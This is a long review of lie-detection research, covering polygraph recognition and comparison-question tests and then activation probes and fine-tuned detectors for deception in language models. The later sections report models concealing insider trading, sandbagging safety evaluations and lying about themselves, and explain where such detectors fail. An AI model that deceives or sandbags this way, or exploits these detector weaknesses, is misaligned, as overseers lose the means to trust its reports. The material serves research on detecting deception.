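The 2023 card game tested the same idea within individuals. In each of eight rounds, 37 players picked a card and chose whether to conceal or reveal it, with a one-euro bonus for success. Their heart rate again fell only when they concealed the card. Their eyes also paused on it less often but for longer, and they blinked less afterwards. Skin conductance rose in both conditions, but more when they revealed the card. Their pupils clearly widened when they revealed it, but the increase when they concealed it was not statistically significant.

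The larger skin and pupil responses to revealed cards seem to conflict with a theory that predicts equal orienting in the two conditions. But the players had chosen which cards to reveal, and they rated those cards as more significant and remembered them better. klein Selle and colleagues regard this choice as a limitation and recommend giving people the same cards to conceal and reveal.

The evidence from brain recordings is more mixed. In the earrings experiment by Feng and colleagues, the P300 results fit the orienting theory, since thieves and witnesses both showed the effect. The evidence that the thieves' slower frontal wave reflects suppression is weaker. The wave was stronger in people who reported trying harder to suppress their responses, with a correlation of −0.37 (negative because the wave is a negative voltage). A correlation of that size would not be statistically significant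 in 20 thieves alone, so the analysis evidently pooled them with the 20 witnesses. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the difference between the two groups.

Earlier experiments disagree about whether concealment changes the P300. According to Feng and colleagues, two found a larger P300 in people who were revealing what they knew, one found a larger P300 in people who were concealing it, and one found no difference. Suppression might weaken the P300 by drawing attention away from the critical item. The 2026 paper *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* had people reveal, conceal or misrepresent a card in front of another person. Its results also favour a combination of orienting and suppression.

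So the test measures more than recognition. Breathing and heart rate may largely reflect an attempt to hide something, so an examiner who relies on them may miss a person who knows the critical item but doesn't try to hide it. Skin conductance also depends on more than whether a person recognizes an item. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested 20 people a week after they had stolen a CD from an office. Their skin responses were larger for the CD and its contents than for the office and a keyring, although they remembered both kinds of detail equally well. Requiring people to answer falsely can also increase the difference between responses to the critical item and the foils, according to earlier studies that Ambach and colleagues cite.

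The 1.7% calculation still holds whatever produces the response, because a consistent difference between the critical item and well-chosen foils requires knowledge. A person who does not know which item is critical can neither orient to its significance nor single it out for suppression. The uncertainty about mechanisms matters more for false negatives, because someone may recognise an item without finding it important or trying to hide it.

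Measures of suppression also cannot distinguish guilty people from innocent people who know the critical item, because an innocent man who heard about the coat from a detective has a reason to hide his reaction too.

### When the examiner does not know the answer

To score any of the tests described so far, someone has to know the true answer. In a searching test, the examiner uses the suspect's responses to find it. If a woman is missing, the examiner might ask, "Is she in City A? City B? City C? Another city?" If the suspect's responses to City C differ from the rest, the police can search there first.

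A searching test is more likely than an ordinary test to mislead the examiner by chance. In an ordinary test, an ignorant person has a one-in-five chance of responding most strongly to the critical item. In a searching test, whichever of the five cities draws his largest response could look like the answer. Suppose the examiner acts only if the same city draws the largest response in at least four of five rounds. If the rounds were independent, this would happen by luck 0.7% of the time for a particular city but 3.4% of the time for any of the five. The rounds are unlikely to be independent, though, since a man whose mother lives in City C may respond to it every time. The examiner also cannot pool several questions, because she does not know which response to count as a hit in each.

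A flat set of responses is also hard to interpret. It may mean that he doesn't know where the woman is, or that she is somewhere not on the list. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen say it supports only the conclusion that he recognises none of the listed items. This is a problem when Japanese examiners use the test to check a suspect's story. If a man who sold a stolen ring claims he found it in the road, an examiner can list other ways he might have got it, such as stealing it or buying it. If his response to none of them stands out, she may conclude that his story is true. But he might have got the ring in a way she did not think of, or his body may not have responded.

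Examiners can cover more possibilities by narrowing them down in stages. Meijer describes an experiment in which groups of five people planned a mock terrorist attack, choosing the country, city and street from a list. The examiners presented five countries while measuring everyone's skin conductance at once. If the group's average response to Italy passed a threshold, they presented five Italian cities. Averaging also makes the examiners less likely to be misled by one person who responds to Italy because of a holiday there. The effects were only moderate, and if the examiners made a mistake at the first stage, every later question would be about the wrong country.

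The test can use a map instead of a list. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) told some of their 81 participants where an attack would take place, then showed all of them a dot moving across a map. As the dot passed the spot, skin conductance rose and breathing became shallower, but only in the people who knew. The examiner did not have to divide the map into five candidate places, but still had to choose a map that included the attack location.

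## How accurate the two tests are in people

Most of the evidence on both tests comes from laboratory studies in which some people act out a crime, others do not, and the researchers know who did what. Investigators in real cases don't have that certainty. Suspects also have far more to lose than students in a study do, and they may take the test long after the crime. Both tests are clearly more accurate than guessing in the laboratory, but their accuracy in police work is much harder to establish.

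### The recognition test in the laboratory

A 2003 meta-analysis by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad pooled the results of 80 laboratory studies of the concealed information test, with 5,198 participants in 169 experimental conditions. Participants committed a mock crime in some studies and did something simpler, such as picking a card, in others. Ben-Shakhar later reported that the average effect size for skin conductance was 1.55 overall and 2.1 in the mock-crime studies.

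An effect size of 1.55 means that people who know the critical items score, on average, 1.55 standard deviations higher than people who do not. Psychologists call anything above 0.8 large, but a test with a large effect size can still misclassify many people. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the examiner sets her threshold so that 5% of the people who do not know the items exceed it. The threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations above that group's average, which is slightly above the average of the people who know the items, so she will catch only 46% of those who know. If she accepts 10% false positives, she will catch 61%.

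A 2014 meta-analysis by Meijer and colleagues covered four bodily measures. Suchotzki and colleagues report its effect sizes for skin conductance, breathing and heart rate, and *Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025) reports its effect size for the P300 brain wave. The table converts these figures, and the 2003 figure for mock crimes, using the same bell-curve assumption.

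| Measure | Effect size | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.89 | 0.74 | 23% | 35% |
| Breathing | 1.11 | 0.78 | 30% | 43% |
| Skin conductance | 1.55 | 0.86 | 46% | 61% |
| P300 | 1.89 | 0.91 | 60% | 73% |
| Skin conductance, mock crimes only (2003) | 2.1 | 0.93 | 68% | 79% |

Each row describes a single measure. According to Ben-Shakhar, several experiments have found that combining measures works better than using the best one alone. The effect on skin conductance is larger when participants have a reason to avoid detection and when the examiner asks more questions.

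A meta-analysis by Elaad, which Matsuda and colleagues cite, pooled error rates instead. On average, laboratory tests wrongly flagged 4.1% of people without the knowledge and missed 19.4% of those with it. This is better than the table suggests, because even a test with an effect size of 2.1 should detect only about 64% of knowledgeable people at that false-positive rate, compared with the 81% Elaad found. The difference may arise because the scores don't follow bell curves, or because the studies Elaad pooled used better versions of the test.

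The newest pooled estimate for the P300 is lower than the one from 2014. Knappe and colleagues combined 54 sets of results and found an average effect of 1.59. They calculated that the effect in a new study would probably fall between 0.31 and 2.87, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.59, barely better than guessing, and 0.98. Because this range is so wide, the average is a poor guide to how well any particular version of the test will work.

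In 23 of the 54 sets of results, there were no innocent participants. Researchers often estimate false-positive rates in such cases by having a computer draw random scores for imaginary innocent people. These scores cannot reveal the false positives that worry the police most, because they leave out the effects of real experiences, such as buying a watch the week before the test or reading about the crime in a newspaper.

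Most participants in these experiments have been students, and offenders might respond differently. Suchotzki and colleagues gave a reaction-time version of the test to 27 inmates of a German youth detention centre and 25 young men outside it. Both groups looked at a picture story and imagined stealing a ring and a smartphone from a handbag. The inmates took an average of 1,033 milliseconds to respond to the critical items and 744 to the foils, while the other men took 1,017 and 786. The inmates' slowdown on the critical items was at least as large as the other men's, which is reassuring. But the experimenter had made everyone repeat the details of the theft before the test, so nobody had a chance to forget them. Everyone tested knew the details, so the study gives no false-positive rate.

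In a more realistic experiment, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, had 20 people steal examination questions from a lecturer's laptop while 19 others waited. All 39 then took a recognition test on seven details of the theft. The polygraph examiner could not interpret five people's charts, but classified 30 of the other 34 people correctly (88.2%). If the five count as failures, the accuracy falls to 77%. A classifier that used eye movements classified 94.9% of all 39 correctly. Both methods had the advantage that the test immediately followed the theft.

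### The dispute over the comparison question test

The comparison question test also does well in the laboratory. The most influential review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of American scientists wrote to advise on using the polygraph for national security. The committee found 52 sets of laboratory results that met its standards, most of them from comparison question tests. They covered 3,099 examinations and had a median AUROC of 0.86. Seven sets of results from real investigations had a median of 0.89.

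Among studies in which examiners wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars they caught ranged from 43% to 100%. The committee found that the studies' quality, size, date and source of funding explained little of the variation in accuracy.

The committee concluded that the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth in specific investigations at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It also believed the published accuracy figures were too high, by an amount nobody could estimate. Laboratory examiners tend to have better training and equipment than those in the field, and they test people straight after the event. The committee compared the polygraph to medical tests, which seldom work as well in general use as in their first trials.

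Another weakness of the laboratory studies is that participants had little to lose, and it is unclear whether this makes the test look more or less accurate than it would be with higher stakes. Higher stakes may make liars respond more strongly to the accusation, which would make the test more accurate, but they may also have that effect on innocent people, which would make it less accurate. The committee found only one laboratory study where the result affected participants' lives outside the laboratory, and it was too small to settle the question.

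In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar argued that the quality of the research had barely changed since the 2003 report and that its conclusions still stood: the test beats chance, but its error rate is unknown. They also accused the test's supporters of misrepresenting the report as evidence for an accuracy of 90% or more.

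The fullest reply came from Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*. They gathered 138 sets of results, covering 11,053 decisions, and deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as too weak. Their main measure, the correlation between the truth and the examiner's verdict, averaged 0.69. A correlation of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance. An inconclusive verdict lowers the correlation less than a wrong one. They also estimated that examiners caught 87.9% of liars and cleared 84.3% of truthful people, but they warn that the studies set their thresholds in too many different ways for these averages to be reliable.

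Honts and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether laboratory results carry over to real cases. They reasoned that if students playing a game are nothing like frightened suspects, as critics claimed, laboratory and field studies should give very different results. The average correlation was 0.64 in the laboratory and 0.76 in the field, which they took as evidence that experiments are a sound guide to real examinations and, if anything, underestimate the test's accuracy. But we would also expect a higher figure in the field if field studies were biased in the test's favour.

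Both sides have professional interests. Ben-Shakhar has spent decades working on the rival test. Handler edited the American Polygraph Association's journal, and Honts and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers who run field studies also work as examiners or as expert witnesses for or against the polygraph.

### How confessions can make a test look better

To measure accuracy in real cases, researchers have to find out who was guilty. Nearly all field studies of the comparison question test rely on confessions, by the person tested or by someone else in the case. In 1991, Iacono gave an example of how relying on confessions could make a worthless test look perfect. Honts and Thurber reprint the example to rebut it in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019).

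Suppose there are 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph that is no better than chance. The police test the guilty suspect first in half the cases. If the first suspect fails, they do not test the second. One in five guilty suspects who fail confesses under interrogation, and nobody else does.

In the 400 cases where the guilty suspect goes first, 200 fail and 40 of them confess. In the other 400, the innocent suspect goes first and 200 pass, so the police then test the guilty suspect in those 200 cases. Of these guilty suspects, 100 fail and 20 confess, which clears the 20 innocent people who had already passed. A researcher who collects the cases settled by a confession will find 60 guilty people, who all failed, and 20 innocent people, who all passed, so the coin appears to be right every time. Its mistakes never enter the study, because a guilty suspect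 who passes does not confess, and the police stop looking when an innocent suspect fails.

Honts and Thurber fairly object that police commonly test every suspect, and that guilty people also confess for other reasons, such as a plea bargain. Both points reduce the bias but don't remove it. Suppose the police always test both suspects and everything else stays the same. Of the 800 guilty suspects, 400 fail, and 80 of those confess. Their confessions clear 80 innocent people, half of whom passed. The coin now appears right 75% of the time. On the same assumptions, a polygraph that was right 80% of the time would appear right 90% of the time.

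Some evidence suggests that the bias is smaller than this in practice. A 1996 field study found the test no more accurate in cases settled by a confession than in cases settled by other evidence. In two other studies, researchers tested people in pairs and estimated accuracy mathematically, without using confessions. They found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.71 for field studies. These results count against a large bias, but there are only two such studies, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar dispute the method.

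Honts and Thurber also point to a review of 215 exonerations that involved polygraph tests. Before their trials, 44 innocent defendants had passed a test and 23 had failed one. That is a false-positive rate of 34%, which is lower than the 50% expected by chance but about twice the rate in the 2021 meta-analysis. The figure is unreliable, though, because an innocent person who fails may be more likely to go to prison and so be included in the review.

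Iacono and Ben-Shakhar accept that the comparison question test beats chance. They object that nobody knows how often it is wrong, and two studies without confessions are not enough to answer that objection. The arguments above work best against the stronger claim that the test is worthless.

Confessions can also be false. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2020) note in *Distinguishing true from false confessions using physiological patterns of concealed information recognition* that some people who confessed later turned out to be innocent. If an innocent man fails a polygraph test and then confesses under interrogation, a field study that treats confessions as proof of guilt will count the false positive as a correct result. Honts and colleagues also take this danger seriously. They cite an analysis of the FBI's policy, which treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Under that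 policy, 83% of innocent people who took the test would have gone on to an interrogation.

### The recognition test in police work

Confessions could distort field studies of the recognition test in the same way, but far fewer such studies exist. In 2012, Ben-Shakhar knew of only two in the scientific literature, both on suspects in Israeli police cases. False positives were as rare as in the laboratory, at 2% in the first study and 5% in the second. Misses were much more common, at 42% of guilty suspects in the first study, which measured only skin conductance, and 20% in the second, which also measured breathing.

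The Israeli examiners may not have given the test a fair trial. They used roughly two questions per suspect, far fewer than researchers recommend, and they ran the test immediately after a comparison question test, when the suspects' responses may already have weakened.

Asking more questions reduces both false alarms and misses, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a culprit has a 75% chance of responding most strongly to the critical item in any one question, and an ignorant person has a 20% chance. An examiner who asks two questions and requires a hit on both will wrongly flag 4% of ignorant people and miss 44% of culprits. If she asks six questions and requires at least four hits, she will wrongly flag 1.7% of ignorant people and miss 17% of culprits.

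Japan has by far the most practical experience with recognition tests. About 100 examiners there carry them out, after a three-month training course. They belong to police forensic laboratories, do not investigate the cases themselves, and no longer use the comparison question test.

Examiners run thousands of tests a year, but there is little published evidence on how accurate the tests are in real cases. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen describe one study of 113 questions that examiners had put to 38 people. Later investigation confirmed that all 38 recognised the critical items. The researchers counted recognition as detected if the response to the critical item differed from the responses to the other items at a lenient level of statistical significance. Skin conductance detected recognition in 52.5% of the questions, heart rate in 49.5%, breathing in 38.1% and the pulse in the finger in 26.2%.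 Examiners combine these measures and ask several questions, so they should do better than this overall, but how much better is unknown. The study also could not measure false positives, because it included nobody who did not recognise the critical items.

Matsuda and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which 36 Japanese examiners judged the charts of 152 people by eye, without knowing that 80 had committed a mock crime and 72 had done nothing. The examiners called 20.4% of the cases inconclusive. In the rest, they detected 86.4% of the people with knowledge of the crime and cleared 94.5% of those without it. If inconclusive cases count as errors, the examiners were right in between 69% and 75% of all cases.

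Japan's Supreme Court accepted polygraph evidence in 1968, but courts discuss the test in only a few of the roughly 5,000 cases each year in which it is used. When they do, the argument is usually about whether the defendant could have responded to a detail for an innocent reason, such as hearing it during questioning, guessing it or having a private worry about it.

### What the recognition test's advantage consists of

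Researchers who call the recognition test more valid may mean that it has a better control, that it wrongly flags fewer people, or that it is more accurate overall. These claims are supported by different kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

Even without accuracy figures, we can see that the recognition test has the better control, because its foils match the critical item, while the comparison questions in the other test do not match the accusation. The National Research Council called the theory behind the comparison question test weak, and even Honts and colleagues grant that the recognition test has good measurement properties. But a sound control protects against only one kind of error, and a culprit who never noticed the coat will pass even a perfectly designed test.

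The evidence for fewer false positives comes from comparing separate sets of studies:

| Test and evidence | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, pooled laboratory studies | 4.1% | 19.4% |
| Recognition, Japanese examiners judging mock crimes (20.4% inconclusive, left out) | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| Recognition, first Israeli field study | 2% | 42% |
| Recognition, second Israeli field study | 5% | 20% |
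| Comparison question, pooled laboratory and field studies | 15.7% | 12.1% |

The recognition test wrongly flags fewer people in every row, but it also misses more of the people it should catch. Part of its advantage may come from a stricter threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, comparison question examiners who tightened their threshold until they wrongly flagged only 4.1% would catch about 67% of liars. The pooled laboratory figure for the recognition test is 81%, so some advantage remains. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different studies with different participants, and Honts and colleagues doubt that their own averages mean much.

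A low false-positive rate matters most when few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose 10 of 100 suspects are guilty. At the pooled laboratory error rates, the recognition test would flag about 8 guilty people and 4 innocent ones, and the comparison question test about 9 guilty and 14 innocent.

The weakest argument for recognition tests is that they are more accurate overall. The National Research Council found a median AUROC of 0.88 in 13 studies of recognition tests and 0.85 in 37 studies of comparison question tests. The difference was not statistically significant, and the averages were closer than the medians. The committee called the evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive".

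That comparison comes from one review using one set of standards, but the two tests were still given to different people in different experiments. A direct comparison would randomly assign suspects to one of the two tests, or give everyone both tests in random order. The Israeli suspects did take both tests, but the recognition test came second, when they may have been responding less.

The two false-positive rates are also hard to compare. The recognition test's low rate comes from laboratory studies in which the innocent participants typically know nothing about the crime, whereas an innocent person in a real investigation may know a good deal about it.

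### Details that leak, and details that culprits forget

Experiments confirm that innocent people who have learned the critical items respond to them more than people who don't know them. How closely they resemble the guilty depends partly on timing. Ben-Shakhar describes two studies in which examiners who tested people straight after a mock crime could not tell informed innocent participants from guilty ones. After a delay, the innocent participants responded less, because they had forgotten more of the details. The delay helps little if a detective has just reminded a suspect of those details.

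Researchers have tried to fix the test by asking about the suspect's actions. Instead of "Was Mr X killed with a gun?", the examiner asks, "Did you kill Mr X with a gun?" An innocent man who knows about the gun can then truthfully say no. In one experiment, this wording significantly reduced false positives among informed innocent people, but half of that group still tested positive. In a later experiment, it made no difference. These results suggest that the test still responds to knowledge rather than guilt, even when the question is about guilt.

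Ben-Shakhar advises against using the test on details that have leaked. Japanese examiners show the suspect the items beforehand, which can identify such details, and one study found that this does not make the test less accurate. But the method depends on the suspect remembering and admitting what he has heard. Nobody knows how often details leak in police investigations. The low false-positive rates in Israel suggest that little had leaked in those cases.

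Matsuda, Nittono and Allen warn that repeated interrogation may give an innocent person false memories of a crime, and that he could then fail the test. The rule against testing leaked details would not help if the police did not realise that their questions had revealed them.

Forgetting causes the opposite error. Laboratory studies mostly avoid this error by testing people within minutes of a short, carefully planned theft. A real burglar may be drunk, frightened or in a hurry, and may not face an examiner for months. Honts and colleagues complain that there is no theory of which details a criminal will remember, so an examiner has to guess. A suspect who does remember may still show no response. In one study that Matsuda, Nittono and Allen cite, about a quarter of people did not sweat measurably in response to things that should have caught their attention.

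People can also deliberately distort their responses to either test, and experiments have shown that this can make both less accurate.

### How many cases are suitable

Celniak and colleagues cite guidelines that require at least four suitable details when an examiner uses the recognition test on its own. The Israeli examiners found about two. Examiners in Japan also sometimes struggle to find enough details that have not become public, which is one reason they often search for facts the police do not yet know.

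Asking about several details works better than repeating a question about one. Matsuda and colleagues cite work by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad in which 12 different questions, each asked once, separated people with and without knowledge much better than one question asked 12 times.

Honts and colleagues argue that suitable cases are rare, citing a 1993 study by Podlesny and their own calculation. Japanese police investigated 817,338 crimes in 2018 and carried out about 5,000 tests, so even the country that uses the test most applied it in only 0.6% of cases. This calculation is a weak argument because the share of suitable cases might be many times higher. The police have no use for the test if they have no suspect, if the suspect admits the crime or if other evidence is already conclusive. With about 100 examiners, they also could not test many more people than they do.

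The comparison question test has a practical advantage, because an examiner can ask, "Did you take the money?" without knowing where it was. Examiners can also use it when they know of no particular crime. American security agencies, for example, have screened employees by asking general questions, such as whether they have had unauthorised contact with foreigners. A recognition test could not be used for such screening, because the examiner has no known detail to hide among the foils.

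The National Research Council concluded, however, that the polygraph is not accurate enough for such screening. Two employees who have committed the same minor breach may disagree about whether it counts, and so respond differently to the same question. Spies are also so rare that if an agency set its threshold low enough to catch most of them, it would wrongly implicate hundreds or even thousands of loyal employees for every spy it found.

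## Probes trained to detect lies

The comparison question test is hard to interpret because the accusation differs from the comparison questions in more than one way. Lie probes have a similar problem, because a probe will learn from any difference between the honest and dishonest examples in its training data. Researchers therefore try to make the two groups alike in everything except honesty.

### Building the probe

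Much recent work builds on a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They start with simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, and pair each with two instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the first as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The second replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After each instruction, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the same words, "The blue whale is the...", as though the model had written them.

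They run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer for each token of the reply except the last five. Without those five tokens, the sentence is not yet true or false, so the probe cannot learn from its truth value. It cannot learn from the topic either, because the two replies are identical. Any difference in the activations must come from the instruction, which they hope has put the model into an honest or deceptive state that the probe can learn to recognise.

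Logistic regression then finds weights that separate the two groups. If y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one, and s is the probe's score, training minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−y·s)).

A deceptive example with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the total before averaging, while one with a score of −2 adds 2.13, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A simpler method subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as the weights. In a two-dimensional example, if the deceptive average is (3, 1) and the honest average is (1, 2), the weights are (2, −1). A new activation of (2, 1) scores 3, and one of (1, 3) scores −1.

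To judge a new reply, the researchers score each token with the probe and average the scores. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that have nothing to do with deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on much richer scenarios than the one-line facts in this training set. In some, the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation, or played a character with a reason to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

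The share of deception caught at a 1% false-positive rate is less secure. The calibration error that Cooney and colleagues found came from choosing a threshold that 1% of the tokens pooled from all the ordinary replies exceeded. The probe, however, judges each reply by its average score. Pooling gives a 200-token reply 20 times the weight of a 10-token one, so a few short replies with high scores could cause false alarms while barely moving the threshold. Correcting the error lowered the catch rate in the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. That result does not show how much the catch rates for insider trading or sandbagging would change. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

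### Asking the model about its last reply

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried adding the question "Was your last response deceptive?", writing "No" as the model's answer and reading the activations at that word. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that this method separated deceptive replies from control replies almost perfectly. The method is attractive partly because the probe always reads the same word, however long or unusual the earlier reply was. The question may also make a lie more prominent in the activations.

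Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the follow-up question itself, which that version left out of its training examples. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie, and asked which country a famous city is in. They then asked each model whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". Some of the liars answered "no", as the honest models did, so the probe could not succeed from the answer alone. The wording of the question made little difference, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 for questions about lying and 0.79 for questions about honesty or truthfulness.

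They ran this probe and three other detectors on 31 models that were prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging if future models are the main concern. But on models that had learned to lie in training, every detector did much worse except the one that read the models' written reasoning.

### From one kind of lie to another

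*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 replies from four open models and differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. In one dataset, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, developers have trained the model to assume that the user is, say, a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. In a third, the user says they want help with something like a biological weapon, and the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

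A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. EleutherAI objects that this definition includes replies that would deceive nobody. In one such reply, the model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

Cooney and colleagues reported that existing detectors were close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. To find out why, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, Cundy and Gleave's collection of truthful and dishonest replies. Its lies are fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four of the benchmark's datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test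 dataset, using a follow-up question.

| What the model lies about | DolusChat probe, 20% depth | DolusChat probe, 66% depth | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

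The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest replies, at least after a follow-up question. The DolusChat probes mostly failed to find it, and in the bottom row they ranked honest replies far above lies. More complex probes did not reliably help, and neither did training on a greater variety of lies. Training on all three types together was not the best option for any of the four datasets. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, so the smaller ones may be due to chance.

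Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar problem within Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' scenarios. They trained a probe on the role-playing scenarios using a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probe scored 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging.

The researchers then reduced the activations to the 100 directions in which the role-playing examples varied most. They used labelled examples of the new kind of deception to choose about 15 of these directions, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-playing examples. This probe scored roughly 0.93 and 0.83 on the two harder datasets, so the role-playing examples contained a more general signal, but ordinary training had favoured other features. An auditor may not have labelled examples of the new kind of deception. When a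 language model instead chose the directions that seemed to represent something general, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether better instructions would produce a better probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9b with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token selections. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the token selection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma probes used only three layers.

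The researchers also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. On ten test datasets, probes trained with the generic "honest" and "deceptive" instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

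That last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers used the answers to choose the probe. But a probe's success wasn't just luck. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the probe designed for that kind beat the generic one on 12 of them.

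Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. This is sensible for a known threat, but it weakens one of the main arguments for lie probes, that the auditor doesn't have to guess what the model is hiding. Specialised probes also missed a lot of deception. On sandbagging, the best one raised the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

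A linear probe is a simple classifier, so a more powerful detector might learn a more general idea of lying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by fine-tuning whole models. They collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but on new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than a model without this training. More variety in the training data did not help either.

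Their results suggest that the simplicity of linear probes is not the main obstacle. Noisy labels may be part of the problem, since GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them. In one setting, the model learned from examples that a star marked the correct answer, then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this a lie but acknowledge that the model may not have had access to the real cause of its choice.

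### What detectors learn in place of lying

Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity between lies predicted detector transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie did. A detector trained on false denials of one ability worked well when the model deliberately played bad chess, where it also pretended to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

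Negation was one of the first such shortcuts researchers identified. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained on true and false statements misclassified the same statements when "not" was added. If most of the false training sentences resemble "The sky is green", a probe can fit the data without learning how to classify "The sky is not blue". Including negated statements in the training data helps.

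Probes can also learn a template. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false replies about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and tested on science and history. It scored a perfect 1.000 in every combination. This rules out topic as the explanation, but the probe may have detected a template that the lies shared across all three subjects. Style can mislead a probe in the same way, and researchers have cited a narrow range of writing styles in the training data as one reason for failures elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the generic probe flagged harmless fiction.

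A lie detector may learn to recognize which model wrote a text rather than whether the text is a lie. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors that used numerical summaries of a reply's text, not activations. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the comparison mixed different models, but only 2% when the sandbagging and honest replies came from the same model. They could also tell two models apart when both were honest. An activation probe could similarly learn to tell models apart if all the lies in its training data came from a specially trained model and all the honest replies came from the original.

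The instruction is harder to remove as a shortcut, because researchers often use instructions to produce lies. In the blue-whale design, only the instruction differs between the two groups. Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the instructions mattered much more than changing the facts. But we would expect the same result if the probes detected traces of the instructions.

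von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from obedience. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a simple question, such as what 7 + 6 is, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. Then they inserted either a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", or a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes scored the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception was a probe built from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", which ranked answers backwards in two of the researchers' four other tests.

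They also had models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. In the second version, both the true and false answers came after the character's prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

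| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave, DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

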